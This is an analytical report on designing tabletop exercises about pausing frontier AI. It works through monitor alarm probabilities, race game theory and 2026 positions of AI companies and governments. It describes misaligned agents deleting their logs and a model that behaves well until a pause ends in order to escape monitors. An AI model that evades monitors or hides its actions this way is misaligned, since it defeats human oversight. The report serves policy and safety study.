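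Outside reviewers with good access to a company's information can still disagree with the company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

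METR published the assessment on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. That delay is longer than A's whole lead over B, which is three months. If AI is speeding up research, a finding about July may no longer describe the company by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

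A company can also change the threshold or relabel the work. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between its previous risk report and the August one. That may have been an improvement, but players should not be able to redefine a trigger after learning that they are close to it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss relabelling in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which concerns limits on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They point out that the most robust definition would count everything a company does, but they prefer one that exempts some safety and product work. They would still rather wrongly include harmless work than wrongly exclude work that speeds up AI. Erring towards inclusion makes sense here too, because a company under pressure will look for the most favourable category.

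### What an alarm is worth

Whichever evidence the designer chooses, players need to know how much an alarm should change their minds. Suppose A has a monitor that flags 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models like A's, 100 are misaligned and 900 are sound. The monitor flags 80 of the misaligned models and 45 of the sound ones. Since 80 of the 125 flagged models are misaligned, an alarm raises the probability that A's model is misaligned from 10% to 64%.

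The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of how common misalignment is. If only 1% of such models are misaligned, then out of 1,000 models the monitor flags 8 of the 10 misaligned ones and about 50 of the 990 aligned ones. The same alarm then raises the probability of misalignment to only 14%. Two players could agree about the monitor and still disagree about the pause, so it helps to ask for their starting estimates before the alarm sounds.

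If the monitor raises no alarm, the 10% probability falls to about 2.3%. But repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If A tests a sound model every month and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how many flags a trigger can produce for each serious incident when such incidents are rare. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, which is one for every 2.3 million flags. Pausing for every flag would have made training impractical.

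A second alarm helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Each alarm sounds in 80% of cases with a real problem and 5% of cases without one, so it multiplies the odds of a real problem by 16. Two alarms therefore raise the odds from 1:9 to 256:9, a probability of about 97%.

Alarms are rarely independent, however. Two monitors may read the same logs, run on the same model or react to the same configuration error. If A's monitor raised the alarm because the agents had deleted their logs, and the players have already raised their estimate because of those deletions, raising it again because of the alarm would count the same evidence twice. The later stages of OpenAI's system do not give an independent second chance to catch a misaligned model either, because they examine only what the first stage passes on.

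Suppose each monitor on its own still catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, but their results are correlated. Once the first has flagged a misaligned model, the second flags it 90% of the time. Once the first has wrongly flagged a sound model, the second makes the same mistake half the time. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of misalignment by only 1.8 (90% divided by 50%), and the probability rises from 64% to 76% instead of 97%. A facilitator should tell players what each alarm is based on and let them work out how much new evidence it adds.

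The 80% is an assumption, and the available evidence measures the share of bad actions caught rather than the share of misaligned models caught. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of a METR pilot study at four frontier companies, reports a catch rate above 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios. If each bad action had an independent 80% chance of being caught, a model that misbehaved three times would have only a 0.8% chance of escaping notice, but one that behaved perfectly until the pause ended would always escape.

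### When the evidence justifies a pause

Under a simple rule for acting on these probabilities, A should pause when the probability of misalignment (p), multiplied by the harm that a pause would avoid if the model is misaligned (H), exceeds the loss from pausing (C). This means pausing when p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

If a 30-day pause costs $2 billion and could avoid $10 billion of harm, A should pause when the probability of avoiding that harm is above 20%. At 10%, the expected benefit is only $1 billion, so A should carry on. One alarm raises the expected benefit to $6.4 billion, which justifies a pause. If A had started from 1%, the same alarm would have raised the expected benefit to only $1.4 billion, which is not enough.

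If a pause would avoid $100 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 2%. A should pause at once and stay paused even if the monitor raises no alarm, because a 2.3% chance of misalignment would remain. Since this monitor cannot change the decision, A needs a better monitor before it can safely resume. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst loss of control should make the risk a national priority. Under this rule, a 5% chance would justify a pause only if the harm avoided were more than 20 times the cost of the pause.

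H is the harm that the pause prevents, which may be much less than the harm a misaligned model could do. H also shrinks with delay. Six months after the first alarm, everyone might be certain that the model was misaligned, but with copies running worldwide, stopping A's machines might prevent only $1.5 billion of harm, less than the pause's $2 billion cost. Players who insist on proof may therefore get it only when a pause is no longer worth its cost.

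A and the government may also disagree about pausing even when they agree on the probabilities. Suppose A would bear the whole $2 billion cost of a pause but only $2.5 billion of the $10 billion in harm, through compensation and lost customers. A's threshold is then 80%, while the government's is 20% if it counts everyone's losses. After one alarm, when the probability is 64%, the government would order a pause and A would oppose it.

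## Modelling whether rivals also pause

Company A's gain or loss from pausing also depends on whether company B pauses. If B pauses too, A keeps its lead and the danger falls a lot. If B continues, A loses its lead and B may build an AI model with the same fault. A formal model can show which combinations of choices are stable.

### Payoffs for companies A and B

Suppose the two companies are equally placed and compete for a prize worth 1. They split it equally if both pause or both continue. If only one continues, it gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 30% if both continue. In a catastrophe, each company loses L times the value of the prize. A company's payoff is its share of the prize minus the risk of catastrophe multiplied by L.

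| Choices | A's share | Risk | A's payoff if L = 2 | If L = 3 | If L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only A pauses | 0.1 | 20% | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Only A continues | 0.9 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Both continue | 0.5 | 30% | −0.10 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

At L = 2, A does better by continuing whether or not B pauses, so continuing is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and each gets −0.10, although each would have got 0.40 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's dominant strategy leads to an outcome that both like less than mutual restraint. In July 2026, Axios used the term for the AI companies' situation.

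At L = 3, A prefers to pause if B pauses and to continue if B continues. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. At L = 5, pausing is the dominant strategy, meaning that A prefers to pause whatever B does.

If B pauses, A gets 0.5 − 0.05L by pausing and 0.9 − 0.2L by continuing, so pausing is better when L is above 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7. If B continues, A gets 0.1 − 0.2L by pausing and 0.5 − 0.3L by continuing, so pausing is better when L is above 0.4/0.1, or 4. Continuing therefore dominates below 2.7 and pausing dominates above 4. Between these values, mutual pausing and mutual continuing are both stable, and A does better by pausing if the probability that B pauses is above 8/L − 2. At L = 3, A should pause only if it is at least 67% sure that B will pause, but at L = 3.5, 29% is enough.

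Small changes to the assumptions change these boundaries a lot. If a catastrophe also eliminated the prize, the boundaries would fall to about 1.6 and 2.7, and a company with L = 3 would pause whatever its rival did.

Assuming equal shares also ignores A's lead. Suppose A stays ahead whenever both make the same choice, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. At L = 3, A still prefers to match B's choice, but B now prefers the opposite of A's. If both pause, B gains by continuing and overtaking A. If A then resumes, B would rather pause, because its smaller share no longer justifies the extra risk. Once B pauses, A prefers to pause too. No combination of choices is stable, so players could reasonably keep switching between pausing and continuing.

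L also depends on whose losses count. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so a board that counts only their money might put L below 1. The board could then face a prisoner's dilemma while a government that counts everyone's losses faces a stag hunt or has no reason to continue.

### Disagreement about the risk

Suppose that L is 5 for both companies, but B thinks each risk is only half as large as A does. Halving the risks doubles the boundaries for B, to about 5.3 and 8. A therefore considers pausing dominant, while B considers continuing dominant. A pauses alone and expects a payoff of −0.90, and B expects 0.40. If A could persuade B to accept its figures, B would pause too and A's expected payoff would rise to 0.25. But A benefits from B's pausing whether or not the figures are right, so B has reason to distrust them.

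At L = 3, the same disagreement puts A in a stag hunt and B in a prisoner's dilemma. If A knows what B thinks, A continues as well, even though it would have paused alongside a rival that shared its view. Two companies that agree about the risk can also fail to pause if each underestimates the other's concern. At L = 3, this happens if each gives the other a 50% chance of pausing.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers the choice of whether to build superintelligence at all, and calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If W is the value of winning and D the harm from doom, the race is a stag hunt when the probability of doom is above W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. An official who puts the probability of doom at 5% would then see a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at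 20% would see a stag hunt. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, which assumes the rival has paused, but it matters to a player who doubts that the rival will.

The main models of racing states barely cover such disagreements. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that both countries see the same risks and leave differing perceptions to future work, as do Roussel and colleagues. A tabletop exercise can partly fill this gap if the designer gives A and B separate briefing cards with different risk figures, then records whether they compare cards and whether either side believes the other's figures.

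### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) largely started the formal literature on AI races. In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

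Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1.5 and two teams dislike losing as much as disaster (enmity e = 1). The formulas give a 25% risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if each knows both. When no team knows any capabilities, increasing the number of teams to five raises the risk to 70%, while halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

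Information is dangerous in this model because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. This doesn't mean companies should hide their progress during a pause, because the model contains no agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In the model, a team also loses no more from a disaster than it would gain by winning, which excludes the high values of L that make restraint attractive.

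Abraham and colleagues remove that limit. Two countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival, and c is the shared cost of risky development. With V₁ = 1, V₂ = 0.2 and x = 0.1, the left side is 0.32. Below that cost both countries accelerate. Above it they are in a coordination game, which here has the structure of a stag hunt.

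No value of c makes restraint dominant in this model, because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the test case, by contrast, the second company to continue raises the risk by ten percentage points, from 20% to 30%. This increase makes pausing dominant when L is above 4. If the second company added only one point, L would have to exceed 40. A designer therefore needs to justify the size of this increase as carefully as the total risk.

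Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops artificial general intelligence. Cooperation is easier when it brings good returns before the final breakthrough and that breakthrough is unlikely in any one round. If the chance of a breakthrough is 5% a round, the temptation to accelerate counts for only a nineteenth as much as the returns from ordinary progress, but at 50% the two count equally. An agreement that was stable for years could therefore fail as a breakthrough becomes more likely, just when the danger becomes acute.

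Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that the rival will accelerate anyway and that the winner takes nearly everything. Both sides suffer equally if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, so a company faces the same expected harm whether it deploys or waits, and the harm doesn't affect its choice. Making the catastrophe worse deters no one and widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage or having the winner share the prize.

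The cancellation works only if the danger is the same whether or not A holds back. That could be true of two companies about to make the same mistake with the same methods. It is less plausible in A's emergency, because A already suspects a particular model and can remove that danger by shutting it down, whatever B does.

Other models include more companies in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. When more firms share the same total resources, they also put more into speed and less into safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that adding labs raises the total risk in its calibrated cases, and that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. If every lab published its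 findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. But actual open-source releases come late and leave out private research, and foreign rivals can use them too.

Some models assume that a disaster harms only the developer who causes it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but may lose their own gains in a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this type. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, and two who never do can expect 68, reduced by the risk they have accumulated. Safety is better for both once that risk exceeds about 13%, but the unsafe choice earns more points in any single round. If developer B reacts to falling behind as the experiment's title describes, developer A's lead may make B less careful. These games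 understate A's interest in what B does, because a disaster caused by B would leave A unharmed.

### Promising to pause if others do

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. A conditional contract turns that preference into a commitment. Suppose A and B can each sign a promise to pause that takes effect only if both sign. If B refuses, signing leaves A's payoff unchanged. If B signs, A's payoff at L = 3 rises from −0.40 to 0.35, and neither company then gains by breaking the promise.

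At L = 2, both companies would still gain by signing, but each could gain another 0.10 by continuing while the other paused. A penalty slightly larger than a tenth of the prize would remove that incentive and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a government fined any company that continued, whatever its rival did, the fine would have to exceed a fifth of the prize to make pausing the dominant strategy.

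Such contracts may break antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that even the mutual auditor proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* might not remove that risk. If one company's failed test makes another company stop work, the arrangement may function like an agreement among competitors to restrict output, even though each company signed separately with the auditor. A legally required pause would not violate antitrust law.

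Without a contract, each firm has to rely on the other's reaction. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops may fall behind its rival for months, and racing until disaster can become a stable outcome. Even with good monitoring, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

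Trust matters too, because a firm may fear that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every stable outcome. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately can also be stable. At moderate trust, better monitoring can initially make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop. Monitoring helps again once detection is fast enough.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that when firms can restart, the threat of renewed racing can keep both at a safe pace. Hidden progress weakens this threat. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that can hide its work for four months can build a two-month lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, firms therefore keep to the safe pace only if hidden work is detected soon enough. Gan adds that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so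 a secret advance takes less time and the other side has less time to react.

Companies can also begin with a smaller step than a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that a laboratory first disclose who has the authority to stop its work, and then sign a contract that lets an outsider stop it. Disclosure doesn't require the laboratory to slow down or reveal what its models can do, so it loses little if its rivals don't follow. For the same reason, disclosure gives rivals little evidence about whether the laboratory would stop.

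### When the leader pauses alone

*Who Can Say No?* warns that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. That depends partly on the size of its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. If Company A paused, B would catch up in only three months.

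Fudenberg and Koh's model of speeds shows the effect of those three months. In the earlier example, a developer three months past the safety threshold had to pause for six. If A is in that position, it closes half of that three-month gap in the first three months, but B then catches up and pushes the frontier forward again. By month six the gap is back to three months and B leads A by three months. If A had never paused, the gap would have been six months. A's pause therefore delays the danger for everyone but doesn't remove it.

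Using up the lead can still be worthwhile if B might join. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader exactly at the safety limit, with a small lead, earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing. If it slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, and then has to resume racing, it earns 0.340. The same equations give 0.370 if the rival slows down too. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will join. This threshold is far below the 67% in the test case at L = 3, mainly because this leader can change its mind after seeing what the rival does.

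With three times the lead, the leader would not gain by slowing down even if the rival were certain to join, because it would give up more profit. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that a bigger lead makes the leader more careful when all teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to complete safety. Their teams earn nothing until someone wins, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's leader profits every day it is ahead. A designer has to decide which model describes A better. A company that depends on current sales to pay for its computers may be less willing to give up its lead than a state project with a secure budget.

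A frontrunner may also pause knowing that its rival won't, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". In their winner-takes-all case with moderate uncertainty, this happens when the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. By pausing while the laggard races, the frontrunner cuts its chance of winning to about 65% and the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 5%. But a paused state can still win the race in this model, so its "pause" looks more like slow, careful development than a real stop, which would lower the frontrunner's chance of winning further.

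A's pause may also change what B believes. Suppose companies with a misaligned model pause half the time, and companies with a sound one pause 5% of the time for other reasons, such as a failed training run. A's pause should then raise B's estimate that A's model is misaligned from 10% to 53%. If companies with sound models paused 25% of the time, the estimate would rise to only 18%. A pause is convincing partly because it can leave a company worse off. Against a rival that continues, a company with L = 2 loses 0.20 by pausing, whereas one with L = 5 gains 0.10, so only a worried company would pause. If the government compensated A for lost business, A would find it easier to pause, but B would learn less from the pause.

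Even if A's pause is convincing, B learns only about A's model. To stop its own work, B must believe that its own model could have the same fault. A can help by publishing the deleted-log evidence and a test that B can run. If A just announces that it has stopped, B may see an opportunity to take A's customers. Still, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so A's restraint may lead B to hurry less even if B never pauses.

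A could also pause for 30 days and offer to extend the pause if B joins. If B refuses, A resumes with two months of its lead left. The offer puts pressure on B only if B believes that A would resume. At L = 3, A would resume because it prefers continuing to pausing alone. At L = 5, A would stay paused whatever B did, so B could carry on if it knew this and took the risk less seriously.

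## Giving companies and governments realistic positions

Company B will rely partly on A's past statements and actions to judge whether A would really resume. A designer can enter this belief as a number in a formal model, but each player in an exercise needs a role brief of a page or less that covers what they want, when they would agree to pause, what they can order and why they might refuse. Companies and governments said enough about pausing in 2026 for a designer to base most of this on real positions. Those positions changed within months, sometimes weeks, so each brief should carry a date.

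### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules dating from 2023, originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, criticised the company for this in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

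By June, Anthropic's position was that it expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that such a pause would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

"Multiple" doesn't specify a number, so the designer has to pick one. If there are six frontier developers and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, all six will join only 26% of the time, but at least four will join 90% of the time. A brief that lets developer A pause only if everyone else does will therefore usually produce no pause, even when each developer is likely to join.

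In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this did not mean halting training. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically. He also feared that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

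1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

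Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In the test case, that step would put an outsider inside A when the agents' logs disappeared. The second step could let A and B pause together, and only the third would cover the rival state's project.

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the alignment of that period's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Someone playing A's chief executive should therefore ask what the safety team would do with 30 days, and may reasonably refuse to pause if nobody has an answer.

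In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

This is hard to reconcile with the June position because of the word "undesirable". A company could call a pause "infeasible" and still expect to join a verified one, if it thinks one will never be on offer. But a chief executive who doesn't want a pause may keep finding the verification inadequate. A designer could give half the groups the June position and the other half the November one, then see whether A's players set a higher standard of proof with the November position.

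Anthropic's actions fit neither position exactly. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no rival had agreed to do the same. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. No incident prompted the delay, according to a statement from Amodei quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The company will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

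Six weeks is half of A's lead over B. A brief based on this behaviour would let A give up some of its lead alone but require partners for a longer pause. The player also should not assume that investors will punish a delay. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how the shares would react to a stop of several months.

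Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of AI research for about 15% of its time as the company's newest, a 60-day wait for 66%, and a 90-day wait for nearly all of it. Researchers could continue with the previous model in the meantime, so even the longest wait would slow their work rather than pause it.

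### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI says that governments should decide the pace of AI. When Anthropic first raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, OpenAI replied that decisions about pace should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios, Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that AI developers might have to set a slower pace to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. When Amodei published his September plan, Altman agreed with it and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). In November, he and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits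 on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would bind every company that accepted them.

When the danger came from its own model, OpenAI stopped training without waiting for its rivals or a government, but it wants a common rule for any wider pause. Someone playing B with this brief could in good faith refuse A's request to join a pause, because B has had no incident and does not think A should set the pace. The same player might agree to join if A shared its evidence and B's model failed the same test.

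Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, but he disagrees with Amodei about who should oversee AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's model as the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft, and Hassabis's as FINRA, the body that US brokers fund to police themselves under federal oversight. In a simulation of Amodei's system, a player can appeal to an official who has the power from the first day to block a model's release, while in Hassabis's the equivalent person works for a body the companies fund.

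In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed that outside experts test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the deployment of a model that failed. He added that tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

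Blocking deployment would do little in A's emergency, because it would not stop A's internal copies or the successor's training. A designer who gives the regulator only this power should expect the players to find that they lack the authority to give the order they want.

### What the employees signed

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July is the closest thing to a shared position across the industry. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the day of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

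| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signers have more influence than these shares suggest, because they include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the notable absence, though Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan in September.

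The signers agreed on a request to the US government but little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which nobody would stop alone. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping and promised to fight any system of "endless unachievable gates". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

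Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement had achieved this breadth through vague language. He argued that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from tests and hack other companies, while signers privately meant the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it should be, because the ambiguity let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same statement.

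That is a fair defence of a petition, but it makes the signatures a poor guide to how staff would respond to an alarm. A's staff could have signed in large numbers and still split over whether deleted logs and a 10% chance of misalignment justify stopping. In a longer game, one player could represent the staff, with a card that sets the probability of misalignment at which they would refuse to keep working. Someone with Gao's view might walk out at 10%, while someone who agreed with the signer who feared endless gates might stay at 60%.

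### The Trump administration

President Trump's statements on AI risk varied considerably in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

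Between the "hoax" remark and the announcement of the task force, the White House showed that it liked voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

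The administration acted much less permissively than this. Its June export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models. Officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after finding capabilities like those that had triggered the earlier restrictions. Nolan describes this as a policy with few rules and little transparency.

The president's actions suggest that he dislikes permanent rules but will restrict a particular company's model at short notice when officials are alarmed. Someone who played him from the speeches alone would refuse every pause. In A's crisis, a 30-day order against one company is therefore plausible, and a standing regulator much less so. A also can't predict the order by reading the law. A designer can reproduce this unpredictability by letting the president act on any briefing that the other players manage to get to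 him.

The condition about China is the most consistent part of Trump's position. In the test case, the state project would need nine months to catch up if A and B paused, so the president can approve a 30-day pause and still be eight months ahead. The briefer should tell the president the number of months, because the player may well not know it and people often talk as though a pause would lose the lead on the first day.

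### China and the September talks

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) judged that the summit produced few breakthroughs, but contrasted Trump's dismissal of the danger with Xi's more measured view that AI must develop under human control.

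The governments agreed to talk but did not agree to limits on either country's AI. The channel still changes what players can do in the exercise. Players in Robot Insurgency wished they had one, and players in a scenario set after September 2026 should have it.

If the American player tells Beijing that agents built on A's model have disrupted two cities and that A, the leading American company, has stopped work, Beijing may respond by checking its own models or by telling the state project to speed up. If the American player says nothing and the agents then turn up on Chinese networks, Beijing may take them for an attack. The facilitator can require the American player to write the actual message in no more than a hundred words, then show the Chinese player only that message.

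Xi's remark about human control gives the Chinese brief a goal but no condition for pausing, so the designer has to infer one. The obvious inference is that China would want the United States to pause at the same time and would want something in return for agreeing to stay behind. In the AI Futures Project's American game, a share of the future was enough. Amodei's plan offers China less, since he wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. A Chinese player could reasonably answer that a country that wants to stop a race does not begin by withholding chips from its rival. An American player could answer that without the controls, the United States would not have enough of a lead to slow down at all. Both arguments are good, and the designer should include each in the relevant brief.

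Trump and Xi also planned to meet twice more before the end of the year. In a game with monthly turns, they could use those meetings to settle what their officials could not. A facilitator who keeps them apart for the whole session may therefore make a pause harder to agree on than it would be in reality.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is four times as long as A's lead over B. In a crisis that lasts weeks, the Secretary-General can convene people and embarrass them, but he cannot order a pause.

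The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is narrower. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

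The alerts could still matter. If both A and B had signed, A would tell B about the deleted logs, and B could test its own model for the same fault. If B were a company like Google or Meta, A would have promised it nothing and might prefer to keep quiet. The designer needs to specify which kind of company B is.

### Those who want a full stop

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, welcomes pacing but thinks it does not go far or fast enough. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that he wants "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". He considers it insane to let AI systems build their successors and hand over the controls when nobody can show that they are aligned. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, as do the signers of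 the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building new data centres for AI. This would not interrupt A's work in the short run, because A already has its chips, but over several years it would limit how much computing power any American company could add. It is therefore a useful option in a race game but not in a crisis meeting.

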